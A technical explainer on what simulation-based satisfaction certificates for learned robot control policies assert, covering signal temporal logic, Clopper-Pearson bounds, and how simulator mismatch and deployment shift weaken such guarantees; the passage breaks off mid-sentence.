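# Simulation-based satisfaction certificates under simulator mismatch and deployment shift

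## What a certificate from simulated runs asserts

A control policy is a rule that determines what a machine does next from what it senses. In a quadrotor drone, the policy takes in position, tilt and speed and sets the thrust of each of the four rotors. Engineers now often obtain policies by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves through trial and error, mostly in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. The simulator also makes it easy to test the finished policy. Engineers run the policy, say, a thousand times, count the runs that break a stated requirement, and use the count to calculate how often the policy could be failing. The result is a satisfaction certificate, a statement that, with a given confidence, a run of the policy meets the requirement with at least a given probability.

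That statement applies to the simulator. Whether it also holds for a real drone depends on a few premises that the headline number does not reflect.

### Policies, simulators and trajectories

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a distribution for the starting state. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) gives the standard definition, which also includes a reward for each step and a discount factor. These are needed while the policy is learning, but not to determine whether a finished policy meets a requirement.

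A run begins with a random starting state. The policy picks an action, the transition law produces the next state, the policy picks again, and so on up to the horizon, the number of time steps over which the requirement applies. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Write ρ for the starting-state distribution, π for the policy and P for the transition law. The probability of a particular trajectory is then a product:

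Pr(trajectory) = ρ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

With continuous states these are densities, but the structure is the same. The satisfaction probability is the total probability of the trajectories that meet the requirement. Changing ρ, π or P can change this probability.

A simulator is a program that produces random trajectories according to this product, so nobody has to write P as a formula. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) calls the simulator "an elaborate random number generator", an apt description here. The statistics use only the outcome of each run, so they don't depend on the size of the model. For example, *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model with 17 billion states using 100 and then 1,000 sampled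 runs.

### Writing the requirement down

Requirements on a moving machine usually concern its whole trajectory. For example, a robot might have to stay at least a metre from every wall, or reach the dock within thirty seconds and stay there. A temporal specification is such a requirement written in a formal language. For real-valued signals such as altitude or speed, the common choice is signal temporal logic (STL), which the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) traces to work by Maler and Nickovic in 2004. The smallest STL formulas compare a signal with a threshold, for example h ≥ 60 for an altitude h in feet. Larger formulas join these with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators that carry a time window: G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until".

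A trajectory either satisfies an STL formula or violates it, and its robustness value measures by what margin. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) gives the rules for computing this value. For a threshold such as h ≥ 60, the robustness is h − 60. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value over its window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

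Suppose a drone's altitude, read once a second from second 0 to second 4, is 90, 74, 66, 71 and 80 feet. The specification is

G[0,4] (h ≥ 60) and F[3,4] (h ≥ 78),

that is, stay at or above 60 feet throughout, and be at 78 feet or more at some reading in the last two. The margins for "always" are 30, 14, 6, 11 and 20, so that half has robustness 6. The margins for "eventually" are −7 and 2, and the larger is 2. The whole formula takes the smaller of 6 and 2, so its robustness is 2 and the trajectory satisfies the specification. Had the lowest reading been 57 feet, the "always" half would have scored −3 and the whole formula with it.

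A positive robustness value implies that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value implies that it violates it. A certificate based on counting uses only the sign, so the choice of units doesn't affect it. The magnitude does depend on units. If a formula combines a margin in feet with one in degrees of tilt, taking the minimum compares unlike quantities, and rescaling one of them can change the value without changing its sign. The magnitude matters for methods that predict robustness, which are discussed later with conformal prediction.

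### From a count of failures to a bound

Statistical model checking estimates such probabilities from random runs, with a guarantee on the error. Each run fails with some unknown probability q. The task is to find an upper bound on q after observing k failures in n independent runs.

The Clopper-Pearson method (1934) bounds the failure probability from above by ruling out values of q that would make the observed result too unlikely. For a chosen error rate δ, such as 5%, the bound is the largest q at which k or fewer failures in n runs would have probability at least δ. Vincent and colleagues prove that this bound lies at or above the true failure probability with probability at least 1 − δ, for any robot, regardless of its dynamics. Software computes the bound as the (1 − δ) quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

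With no failures the calculation fits on one line. The chance of 1,000 clean runs at failure probability q is (1 − q)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.00299.

So a thousand runs without a failure support the claim that the policy fails at most about 0.3% of the time, or meets its specification at least 99.7% of the time, at 95% confidence. One failure in the thousand would have raised the bound to about 0.47%, and five to about 1.05%. (These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval splits the error rate between its two ends, and for zero failures its upper end sits at 0.37%.)

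The choice of formula affects both whether the stated confidence holds and how tight the bound is. The textbook interval is the observed failure rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point, as if a thousand clean runs had proved that the policy never fails. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, class this interval and several refinements of it as unsound, meaning that for some true probabilities the intervals exclude the true value more often than their stated confidence allows. Hoeffding's inequality, which many tools use, is sound but loose. For zero failures in 1,000 runs, it gives a bound of 3.9%, about thirteen times the exact one.

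A tester can also lose the confidence guarantee by recomputing the interval after every run and stopping as soon as it looks narrow enough. This happens even with Clopper-Pearson intervals, because the interval's width depends on the observed failure rate. In the survey of tools by Budde and colleagues, five of the eight that estimate a probability from a preset number of runs used a sound method by default. Of the ten that determine the number of runs needed to reach a preset precision, two did. A certificate's stated confidence may therefore be wrong even as a claim about the simulator.

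A sound test can be hard to pass. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci took 25 published policies for simulated walking robots from the public library RL Baselines3 Zoo and checked each for falls or other unsafe states, with the allowed failure probability and the error rate both set to 1%. Six policies passed, but none of the four for the humanoid robot did.

### Two probabilities in one statement

"At least 99.7%, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities. The 99.7% is a lower bound on the share of all possible runs of this policy in this simulator that meet the specification. The 95% describes how reliably the test produces a true bound. If many teams each drew their own 1,000 runs and computed their own bound, at least 95% of the teams would get a true one. Each team's bound is either true or false, and the team cannot tell which.

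Vincent and colleagues ran such a repetition with simulated robots, including a four-legged "Ant" that succeeds if its torso stays within a normal range of heights. They drew 1,000 fresh batches of 100 runs each and computed a bound from each batch, with the error rate set at a generous 20%. Some of the bounds on the Ant's failure probability fell below the true value, but no more than the permitted 20%.

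Raising the confidence level also takes far fewer extra runs than lowering the bound on failure probability. With 1,000 clean runs, moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the bound only from 0.30% to 0.69%. Cutting the bound by a factor of ten at the same confidence takes ten times as many runs, all of them clean. High confidence is therefore not evidence of a very reliable policy, since it can be reached with relatively few runs.

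A 95% confidence level means that a policy whose true failure probability exceeds the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that 95% of certified policies meet the threshold. For example, if a laboratory submits only bad policies, a few will pass, and all of its certified policies will be bad.

### The premises

With everything it depends on in view, the certificate from the worked example reads:

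> With 95% confidence over the draw of 1,000 independent runs, the policy π meets the specification φ with probability at least 99.7%. The policy is frozen before the test. Each run starts from a random state with distribution ρ and moves under the transition law P, and φ is evaluated on the simulator's own signals over H time steps.

The certificate covers **one fixed policy**, meaning a single function from inputs to actions. Retraining produces a different function, and so does fine-tuning on the physical robot, which Curcio, Mancini and Tronci name as a next step for their method. Smaller changes can also alter the function. Their networks rescale each sensor reading using a running average and spread gathered during training. If those statistics kept updating after deployment, the same reading would come to produce a different action even though the network's weights had not changed.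 The test runs must also have played no part in training, and a developer who uses the same runs to pick the best of several policies needs a statistical correction, which a later section covers.

The certificate applies only to the simulator's transition law, P. Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator "exactly represents the stochastic dynamics encountered during execution", but note that no simulator does. A wrong mass, a friction model that ignores dust, or an unmodelled ten-millisecond motor delay would make P differ from the real dynamics. Such an error changes the satisfaction probability, so more simulated runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

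A certificate from simulated runs applies only to the distribution of starting states used in those runs. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) is unusually explicit about this. It specifies starting states spread uniformly over an ellipsoid in the space of positions, angles and velocities, and a random process for the disturbances. The premise fails if a run starts outside the ellipsoid or, less obviously, if the states inside it are weighted differently, because the certified figure is an average over starting states. A policy that fails from every state in a part of the ellipsoid holding 0.2% of the probability can have a correct certificate of 99.7%, yet fail on every mission for an operator who always starts there.

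The binomial calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Simulators draw their randomness from a numerical seed. If everything random depends on that seed, a script that cycles through 100 seeds ten times produces 1,000 files but only 100 distinct runs. If all 100 are clean, the correct upper bound on the failure probability is 2.95%, about ten times the bound for 1,000 independent clean runs. Runs can also become dependent when state leaks from one into the next, for example because a physics engine does not fully reset, and this is harder to detect.

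A certificate applies only to the specification and signals used to compute it. In a simulator, the altitude in "h ≥ 60" is the true altitude, but on a real drone it is an estimate from a barometer or a camera. That estimate affects the drone's behavior if the policy uses it, and the verdict if the check uses it. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo flew their quadrotor in an indoor arena with a motion-capture system, which keeps the measured position close to the true one, but few workplaces have such a system. The sampling rate also matters. The example above had one reading a second, so a dip to 55 feet between readings would have gone unrecorded. The specification also includes a time horizon, so a certificate for twenty seconds of flight does not cover anything after that.

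### When only the starting state is random

Many simulators contain no randomness once a run has begun. In Vincent and colleagues' experiments with MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics research, the dynamics were deterministic and all the uncertainty came from the starting state, which had a Gaussian distribution around a nominal pose. Similarly, the randomness in the F-16 fighter simulator in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) came from ten starting quantities, including air speed, angle of attack, roll and altitude, each drawn uniformly from a range.

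In such a simulator the starting state decides the outcome, so repeating a run from the same start adds no information. The certificate measures only the probability that a start drawn from ρ leads to a satisfying trajectory. If a drone simulated in still air completes a thousand runs without a violation, those runs bound the probability that a start leads to a violation in still air. They contain no evidence about gusts, slipping feet or dropped sensor packets, because no run included any of these.

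Developers can add more randomness to the simulation. Fan and colleagues fold every uncertain quantity, such as sensor error or a design parameter, into one random vector drawn at the start of each run, after which the model is deterministic. Their guarantee then covers these quantities, but only relative to a distribution that the user supplies, so it depends on that distribution being well chosen. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci certified policies in the standard MuJoCo tasks, with the default starting states and no disturbance, and then ran separate experiments with 1% random noise on sensors and actuators. With noise, the certified minimum reward fell from 12,240 to about 10,978 for the humanoid and from 6,482 to about 4,722 for a two-legged walker. They trained new policies for the noisy tasks, so the drop does not show how much noise would affect the original ones. Both humanoid certificates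 have the same form and the same pair of 1% figures, so a reader has to look up the disturbance model to know which one includes noise.

### Simulator mismatch and deployment shift

The premises about dynamics and starting states can fail in two situations that call for different responses. Simulator mismatch is a difference between the trajectory distributions of the simulator and the real system at the time of certification, caused, for example, by an incorrect friction value in the simulator. Deployment shift is a change after certification, such as when the drive belt wears, the drone moves to a windier site, or someone updates the policy. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) observe in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that most verification methods assume known or closely approximated dynamics, while systems in use face model mismatch, disturbances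 and environments that change over time.

Either kind of difference needs a measure, and the one that recurs most often is total variation distance. For two distributions over trajectories it is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

TV(P_sim, P_real) = max over events A of |P_sim(A) − P_real(A)|.

The total variation distance between two trajectory distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same trajectory. Suppose a simulated cart starts at a uniformly random point between 0 and 1 metre along a rail, and the real cart between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. The event "starts below 0.1" has probability 0.1 in the simulator and 0 in reality. No other event about the starting point has a larger gap, so the distance between the two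 starting distributions is 0.1. This distance is useful for certificates because "meets the specification" is also an event, so its probability in the simulator and in reality can differ by at most the distance between the trajectory distributions. Its weakness is that it ignores how close the trajectories are to each other. Two deterministic simulators whose friction differs in the sixth decimal place can be at distance 1 even though their trajectories are almost identical.

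Experiments rarely isolate the cause of a failure. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo certify a policy on a small region of starting states, enlarge the region, retrain, and certify again. They then tested first-stage and final-stage policies, all certified at the 1% level in the training simulator, outside that simulator. On the cart-pole, a cart that must balance an upright pole, the first-stage policy trained without noise failed to stabilise the system. Both first-stage quadrotor policies failed to complete a course of waypoints in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, whereas the final-stage policies completed it there and then on a real drone. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo conclude that a large certified region is essential for transfer. However, the two simulators had different dynamics, each new waypoint changed the drone's position relative to its goal, possibly placing it outside the small region of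 the first certificate, and the final-stage policies had trained for longer. None of the failures contradicts a certificate, since each occurred under a transition law, and perhaps from starting states, that the certificate did not cover.

The mathematics is often the same for a mismatch that was there from the start and a shift that came later. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) assumes that the distribution the system meets in use is within a stated distance of the one that supplied the data, and its theorem is the same in both cases. In practice, the cases differ in how an engineer can obtain that distance. Trials on the real system before deployment can measure a mismatch but not a shift that has not happened yet, so for a shift the engineer must either assume a limit in advance or watch for it in operation.

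## How simulator error changes the probability of satisfaction

Suppose a policy fails in 1% of simulated runs and in 2% of real ones. An engineer who simulates it n times observes some failure rate, and that rate misses the real one by the sum of two errors:

observed rate − real rate = (observed rate − simulator's rate) + (simulator's rate − real rate).

The first bracket is sampling error. Its standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99 / n), or 0.31 percentage points for 1,000 runs, 0.10 for 10,000 and 0.01 for a million. The second bracket is the error from simulator mismatch, which is one percentage point at every n. The confidence bounds in the previous section account only for sampling error.

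In stochastic simulation, *Uncertainty Quantification using Simulation Output* (2023) distinguishes output uncertainty, which comes from too few simulation runs, from input uncertainty, which comes from having too little real-world data to fit the simulation's input probability distributions. Song, Nelson and Pegden (2014) point out that the usual advice on how many runs to make takes the fitted distributions as given, and so leaves out a potentially large source of error. A certificate about the real system also needs a limit on the mismatch error, and one way to get it is to start from the simulator's error in a single step.

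### From an error per step to an error per run

Let e₀ be the total variation distance between the simulated and the real distribution of starting states. Let e be a number such that, from every state and for every action, the simulated and the real distribution of the next state lie within total variation distance e. Write p_sim and p_real for the two satisfaction probabilities of one fixed policy over H steps. Then

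|p_sim − p_real| ≤ 1 − (1 − e₀)(1 − e)^H ≤ e₀ + He.

The proof uses a coupling, which is a way of generating a simulated run and a real run together so that each has the right distribution on its own and the two agree as often as possible. For example, suppose that after a single step the simulated drone is level with probability 0.90 and tilted with probability 0.10, while the real drone is level with probability 0.88 and tilted with probability 0.12. The distributions share 0.88 of "level" and 0.10 of "tilted", an overlap of 0.98, and the total variation distance is the remaining 0.02. The coupling makes both drones level with probability 0.88, both tilted with probability 0.10, and the simulated drone level but the real one tilted with probability 0.02. The simulated drone is then level with probability 0.88 + 0.02 = 0.90 and the real one is tilted with probability 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12,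 as required, and the two runs differ with probability 0.02, equal to the total variation distance.

Now build two whole runs like this. The starting states agree with probability at least 1 − e₀. As long as the runs have agreed so far, the policy receives the same input in both and takes the same action (a policy that randomises can use the same random draw for both). The next states then agree with probability at least 1 − e. After H steps, the two trajectories are identical with probability at least (1 − e₀)(1 − e)^H. Identical trajectories either both meet the specification or both break it, so the two satisfaction probabilities can differ by no more than the chance that the runs have separated. The content of the specification plays no part, provided that H steps settle the verdict. (As H grows the bound approaches 1, so specifications with no time limit need another argument.)

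Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same overlap argument to improve a standard reinforcement learning bound on how much model error can change a policy's expected reward. The usual proof adds an error at every step. They observe that the total misplaced probability soon exceeds 1, whereas the overlap is multiplied by 1 − e at each step and never falls below zero. (They measure e by a distance twice as large as total variation, so their factor is 1 − e/2.) Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that the satisfaction probability of any requirement in a time-bounded temporal logic changes by at most 1 − (1 − e)^k over k steps. Their version also covers pairs of models whose states correspond only approximately.

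With e = 0.001, e₀ = 0 and H = 500, the bound is 1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39, and its linear version is 0.50. At 50 steps a second, the rate Curcio, Cao and Caccamo use for their cart-pole and quadrotor, 500 steps take ten seconds. A simulator certificate of 99.7% therefore supports a real-world lower bound of only about 60%, even though the simulator gets the next state "wrong" at most once in a thousand steps. Over twenty seconds, the bound rises to 0.63, while the linear version reaches 1 and is uninformative. To keep the possible loss over ten seconds below one percentage point, e must be no more than about 0.00002, or one step in 50,000.

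### When the bound is reached, and why it is usually loose

A simulator might model a drone's motors as never failing, while the real motors cut out permanently with probability 0.001 at each step. If the specification requires the motors to keep running for 500 steps, the satisfaction probability is 1 in simulation and 0.999^500 ≈ 0.61 in reality, so the gap equals the bound exactly. Bian and Abate use a chain of this kind to prove that no smaller formula in e and k alone is valid for every system.

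Simulator error does less damage in most systems than in this example, where the error is at its full size at every step, it always does harm, and a single departure from the simulated run permanently decides the verdict. Suppose instead that the simulator omits a jolt, again with probability 0.001 per step, and the policy recovers from 99 jolts in 100. The chance of a failure over 500 steps is then about 0.5%. The bound is still 39%, because the coupling treats a run as lost from the first jolt onwards.

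Small steady errors lead to a different kind of overestimate. Suppose the simulator adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre to the drone's position at each step, and the real drone has the same noise plus a constant drift of 2.5 micrometres per step. The distance per step is about 0.001, so the horizon bound is again 0.39, but the exact total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions is only about 0.022. Over 500 steps the drift adds up to 1.25 millimetres, which is small compared with the accumulated noise, whose standard deviation is about 22 millimetres. The horizon bound is much larger than the exact distance because the step-by-step argument applies the full 0.001 at every step.

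Bian and Abate interpret such distances in terms of how well an observer can tell two systems apart. A fair coin picks one of the systems, and an observer who knows both sees one trajectory and guesses which system produced it. If the distance is d, the best possible observer guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + d/2, which is 70% for the motor example and about 51% for the drifting drone. The observer may use any feature of the trajectory, but a certificate depends only on whether the trajectory satisfies the specification, so two systems can be easy to tell apart and still fail equally often.

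Bian and Abate also work through a model small enough to solve exactly. It describes the weather at a resort and treats humidity as continuous. They approximate it by dividing humidity into 1,000 cells, which gives e = 0.001. In the approximate model, the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three is 0.3654, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact probability is 0.3658, so the actual error is about 0.0004, about a seventh of the bound. This example covers only three steps and its error is small by design, so it is not evidence that the same ratio would hold for robots.

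For deterministic systems such as the earlier pair with slightly different friction, e is 1, so the bound is 1 at any horizon and gives no information. The later discussion of worst-case guarantees covers distances that avoid this problem.

### Bounding the shift in outcomes directly

Vincent and colleagues leave the steps aside and compare the outcomes of whole runs. They give each run a cost, where higher is worse, and measure the mismatch by a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance:

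max over thresholds x of [Pr(simulated cost ≤ x) − Pr(real cost ≤ x)].

The distance is large when the real system has far fewer runs below some cost than the simulator has. It is zero if the real system does at least as well at every threshold, even if the two differ in other ways. For a pass-or-fail specification, with cost 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the distance is the amount by which the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one. α denotes an upper bound on this distance. The total variation distance between trajectories bounds the difference in probability of any event, including "the cost is at most x", so α never needs to exceed it. The horizon bound therefore gives a valid but usually loose value for α.

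Besides the failure probability, their analysis covers the τ-quantile of the cost, the mean cost, and the mean cost over the worst 1 − τ of runs. The τ-quantile, which they call value-at-risk, is the cost that a run stays at or below with probability τ. If the cost is minus the robustness value of an STL formula, a negative upper bound on the τ-quantile shows that runs satisfy the formula with probability at least τ. For each of these quantities, they derive the confidence that remains after a shift of α and a robust bound that keeps its stated confidence under that shift. In the table, δ is the nominal error rate, B(k; n, q) is the probability of at most k events in n runs when each has probability q, and g is the margin √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

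| Quantity bounded | Confidence guaranteed after a shift of α | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1 − B(k* − 1; n, q_sim), where k* is the smallest k with B(k; n, q_sim + α) ≥ δ | Add α to the ordinary bound |
| τ-quantile of cost | B(k − 1; n, τ + α), where k is the smallest value with B(k − 1; n, τ) ≥ 1 − δ | Bound the (τ + α)-quantile instead |
| Mean cost, or mean of the worst runs | 1 − exp(−2n(g − α)²), for α small compared with g | Use g + α in place of g |

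In the first row, the ordinary bound rises with the number of failures in the test, and k* is the smallest number for which it reaches q_sim + α. The bound covers the real failure probability if the simulated runs contain at least k* failures, so the surviving confidence is the probability that they do. In the second row, the ordinary method sorts the n costs and reports the k-th smallest. With 100 runs, τ = 0.7 and a nominal confidence of 80%, it reports the 75th smallest cost, and a shift of α = 0.05 cuts the guaranteed confidence to about 45%. In the third row, the margin g is the amount of probability the method moves to the worst possible cost as a precaution. A shift uses up part of this margin, and the robust version adds that part back.

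Vincent and colleagues tested the second row on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, by altering the noise in its starting state. They computed bounds from runs with one noise level, then gave the "real" system a different level. For each real noise level, they estimated the true quantile from 10,000 runs and computed 1,000 separate bounds to see how many covered it. The observed confidence never fell below the formula's prediction. When the real noise was lower than the simulated noise, the observed confidence rose, even though the formula predicted that it would fall. This can happen because the formula uses a distance that takes the maximum over all thresholds, which may reflect a difference at some very low cost that doesn't affect the quantile in question. A sharper formula exists, but it requires knowing exactly which simulated quantile matches the real one, and a tester would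 rarely know that.

A second test, with the four-legged Ant, used robust bounds on the failure probability with α set to 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Whenever the real failure probability exceeded the simulated one by no more than α, the bounds held with at least their nominal confidence. Both tests used a simulator in place of the real system and changed only the starting noise. They therefore check the mathematics and how conservative the bounds are, but provide no evidence about how large α is for a physical robot.

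### More runs and the same gap

The policy from the start of this section fails 1% of the time in simulation and 2% in reality. The engineer uses simulation runs to compute an ordinary upper bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence. That bound holds for the real system if it is 2% or more.

| Simulated runs | Expected failures | Failures needed for a true bound | Bound if the expected number occurs | Chance that the bound is true |
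|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 4.7% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 13 | 1.7% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 177 | 1.2% | less than one in a billion |

With 100 runs, even a test without failures gives a bound of 2.95%, so no result can lead the engineer to a false claim. This holds up to 148 runs. At 149, a test without failures first gives a bound below 2%. Such a test has a 22% chance, so the confidence drops at once from 100% to 78%. It then falls unevenly towards zero as runs are added. The calculation remains correct for the simulator throughout, but the bound approaches the simulator's 1% and loses the wide margin that happened to cover the real 2%.

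Suppose a regulator requires evidence that the policy's failure probability is at most 1.5%, but its real failure probability is higher. The policy cannot pass with 100 simulated runs, but it passes about a third of the time with 1,000 and more than 99% of the time with 10,000. Extra simulation makes the false certificate more likely and also makes it look better supported. This happens only if the simulator underestimates the failure probability. If it overestimates that probability, the bound converges to a value above the real one and remains valid. Which error is more likely depends partly on how the policy was produced, as discussed in the section on policy-dependent error.

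In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) found the same pattern when language models stand in for people answering surveys. In their illustration, 40% of people would give a certain answer, but 60% of simulated people do. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include 40%, but from about 18 answers on, it is too narrow. They therefore limit the number of simulated answers. To set the limit, they take similar questions for which real answers exist and choose the largest number at which the intervals still miss the real result only rarely.

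If a trustworthy α were available for robots, limiting the number of runs would make the bound looser than necessary. In the example, 148 runs with one failure give a bound of about 3.2%. Ten thousand runs with 100 failures, plus α = 1%, give about 2.2%, and this bound does keep its 95% confidence. Huang and colleagues' method doesn't require anyone to state the size of the mismatch, but it needs real results from a collection of similar tasks. Its guarantee is an average over such tasks, so it can be wrong about any particular one.

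Simulation alone cannot bring the robust bound below α. To show with 95% confidence that the real failure probability is at most 1%, an engineer needs 299 simulated runs without a failure if the simulator is perfect, 598 if α is 0.5%, and 2,995 if α is 0.9%. If α is 1% or more, no number of runs is enough.

### The size of the mismatch is unknown

All of these results take e or α as given, but an engineer usually knows neither. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that specifying α precisely depends on the problem and "may be challenging"; they recommend the robust bounds as a principled way to be cautious with an inaccurate simulator. If α is a guess, though, the certificate's confidence level doesn't account for error in that guess. For example, if someone chooses α = 0.5% because it sounds careful, a 95% confidence level accounts for chance variation in the simulated runs, but not for the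 possibility that α is really 3%.

The formulas can also give the largest mismatch a conclusion can tolerate. If 1,000 simulated runs without a failure bound the simulated failure probability at 0.30%, and the real failure probability must be at most 2%, the policy meets the requirement for any α up to 1.70 percentage points. Over 500 steps, the horizon bound guarantees such an α if the simulator's error per step is below about 0.000034, or one step in 29,000. An engineer who cannot estimate the mismatch may still be able to judge whether the drone meets unmodelled gusts more often than that. If it does, the policy may still be safe, because the horizon bound is so loose, but this argument does not establish that it is.

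Measuring α by experiment can make the simulator redundant. Suppose the simulated failure probability is practically zero and the engineer wants to show that α is at most 0.5%. Without further assumptions, that takes 598 failure-free runs of the same policy on the real machine, which would be enough to certify the policy without the simulator. A useful α therefore has to come from something less demanding than repeated real trials of the finished policy.

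A real run of 500 steps supplies 500 transitions for measuring single-step error, but only from states that the robot visited. The coupling argument needs a limit on the error at every state and action that could occur. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) addresses a similar difficulty with simulators that predict how a person would respond to a treatment. It also defines a simulator's fidelity by a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, and it separates what can be tested with real data from what cannot. Predicted outcomes can be tested for treatments that people received. For an untried treatment, claiming accuracy requires assuming that the error carries over, and errors may compound over a long horizon even when each step looks well calibrated. A robot's new policy resembles an untried treatment because an α measured with the old policy may not apply to it.

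Some methods obtain limits on the error from data. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a limit on the simulation gap that holds over the entire state space with a stated confidence, but it requires smoothness assumptions and dense sampling. The limit applies to the distance between the expected next states of the simulator and the real system, so it does not directly give the e in the horizon bound. A later section examines such measurements.

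Another approach is to base the guarantee on real data instead of the simulator. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) trains candidate policies in simulation but certifies each one on trajectories that an existing safe policy has collected in real operation. A poor simulator therefore cannot invalidate the certificate, but it can increase the amount of real data the method needs. The method also requires an initial policy that is safe enough to operate while it collects those data.

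## Specifications with no time limit

The horizon bound gives no information about requirements such as "always stay safe" or "keep returning to the dock forever", which have no last step. A sharper bound would not help, because an arbitrarily small simulator error can change the probability of meeting such a requirement from 1 to 0.

A two-state model is enough to show this. A drone is either flying or crashed, and a crashed drone stays crashed. A flying drone never crashes in the simulator, but in the real world it crashes with probability one in a million at each step. The requirement is never to crash.

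| Steps | Flying time at 50 steps a second | Satisfaction probability in the simulator | Satisfaction probability in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 100% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 33 minutes | 100% | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 hours | 100% | 36.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 56 hours | 100% | 0.005% |
| No limit | | 100% | 0% |

Runs of a thousand steps look almost the same in the simulator and on the real drone. Only one real run in a thousand contains a crash, so an engineer who flew a thousand of them would have a 37% chance of seeing no crash. Lowering the per-step crash probability to one in a billion delays the crash but leaves the last row of the table unchanged.

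The error can also make a simulator too pessimistic. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) uses a two-state model in which the requirement is to visit the second state infinitely often. If the simulator has no transition to that state but the real system has one with a tiny probability, the satisfaction probability is 0 in simulation and 1 in reality.

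### Missing transitions and wrong probabilities

In both examples the simulator lacks a transition that the real system has. A simulator that allows exactly the right transitions, but gets their probabilities slightly wrong, does much less harm. Chatterjee proves this for models with finitely many states. Let d be the largest difference between corresponding transition probabilities in the two models, η the smallest positive transition probability in one of them, and |S| the number of states, including any memory needed to track the requirement. If the two models allow the same transitions, the satisfaction probabilities of a fixed policy differ by at most

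(1 + d/η)^(2|S|) − 1.

The bound does not depend on how long the system runs. It covers every requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), which applies operators such as "always" and "eventually" to true-or-false statements, usually without time windows. With 10 states, η = 0.01 and d = 0.00001, the difference is at most about 2%.

The reason is that every run of a finite model eventually enters a set of states that it cannot leave, and then visits each of them infinitely often. The possible transitions alone determine which such sets exist and which satisfy the requirement, so the transition probabilities affect only the chance of ending up in one that does. That chance is a ratio of two polynomials with non-negative coefficients and degree at most |S|. If every transition probability is right to within a factor of 1 + d/η, each polynomial is right to within that factor raised to the power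 |S|, and the ratio is right to within that factor raised to the power 2|S|. The argument fails when the model is missing a transition, because no finite factor relates zero to the true probability.

Because the bound divides d by η, errors in rare transitions matter even when they are small in absolute terms. Suppose that at each step in the simulator, a hovering drone lands safely with probability one in a million, crashes with the same probability, and otherwise keeps hovering. Suppose also that the real crash probability is two in a million, while the landing probability is unchanged. No transition probability is wrong by more than one in a million, but the chance of eventually landing safely is 1/2 in the simulator and 1/3 in reality.

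Chatterjee argues that the same-transitions assumption is often realistic because engineers typically know which variables a step can change and lack only the exact probabilities. The assumption is more plausible for a communication protocol than for a drone, whose simulator may have no state for a cracked propeller.

### Certifying from samples alone

An engineer who suspects a missing transition could look for it in runs of the real system, but no finite number of runs can rule it out. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a coin. The probability of eventually throwing heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and no finite series of tails shows that heads is impossible. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded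 Temporal Properties*, compare methods for checking a system whose behaviour is already fixed. Methods for time-limited requirements need only runs of the system, while methods that give guarantees for unlimited ones also need information such as a list of the possible transitions or a lower bound on their probabilities.

The best-known impossibility proof concerns learning a policy. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the learned policy is close to the best one, with a chosen confidence, after a number of samples that can be bounded in advance. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL requirement has such a guarantee in all environments if and only if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of a run always determine whether the run meets the requirement.

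Their proof uses pairs of environments like the following. A robot has two actions. One takes it to the goal with probability p, the other takes it to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. In the second environment the actions swap roles. Always choosing the right action reaches the goal with probability 1. Until the robot first moves, however, its observations are the same in both environments, so no algorithm can have a better than even chance of picking the right action in both. To keep the chance of failure at or below δ, the algorithm needs at least

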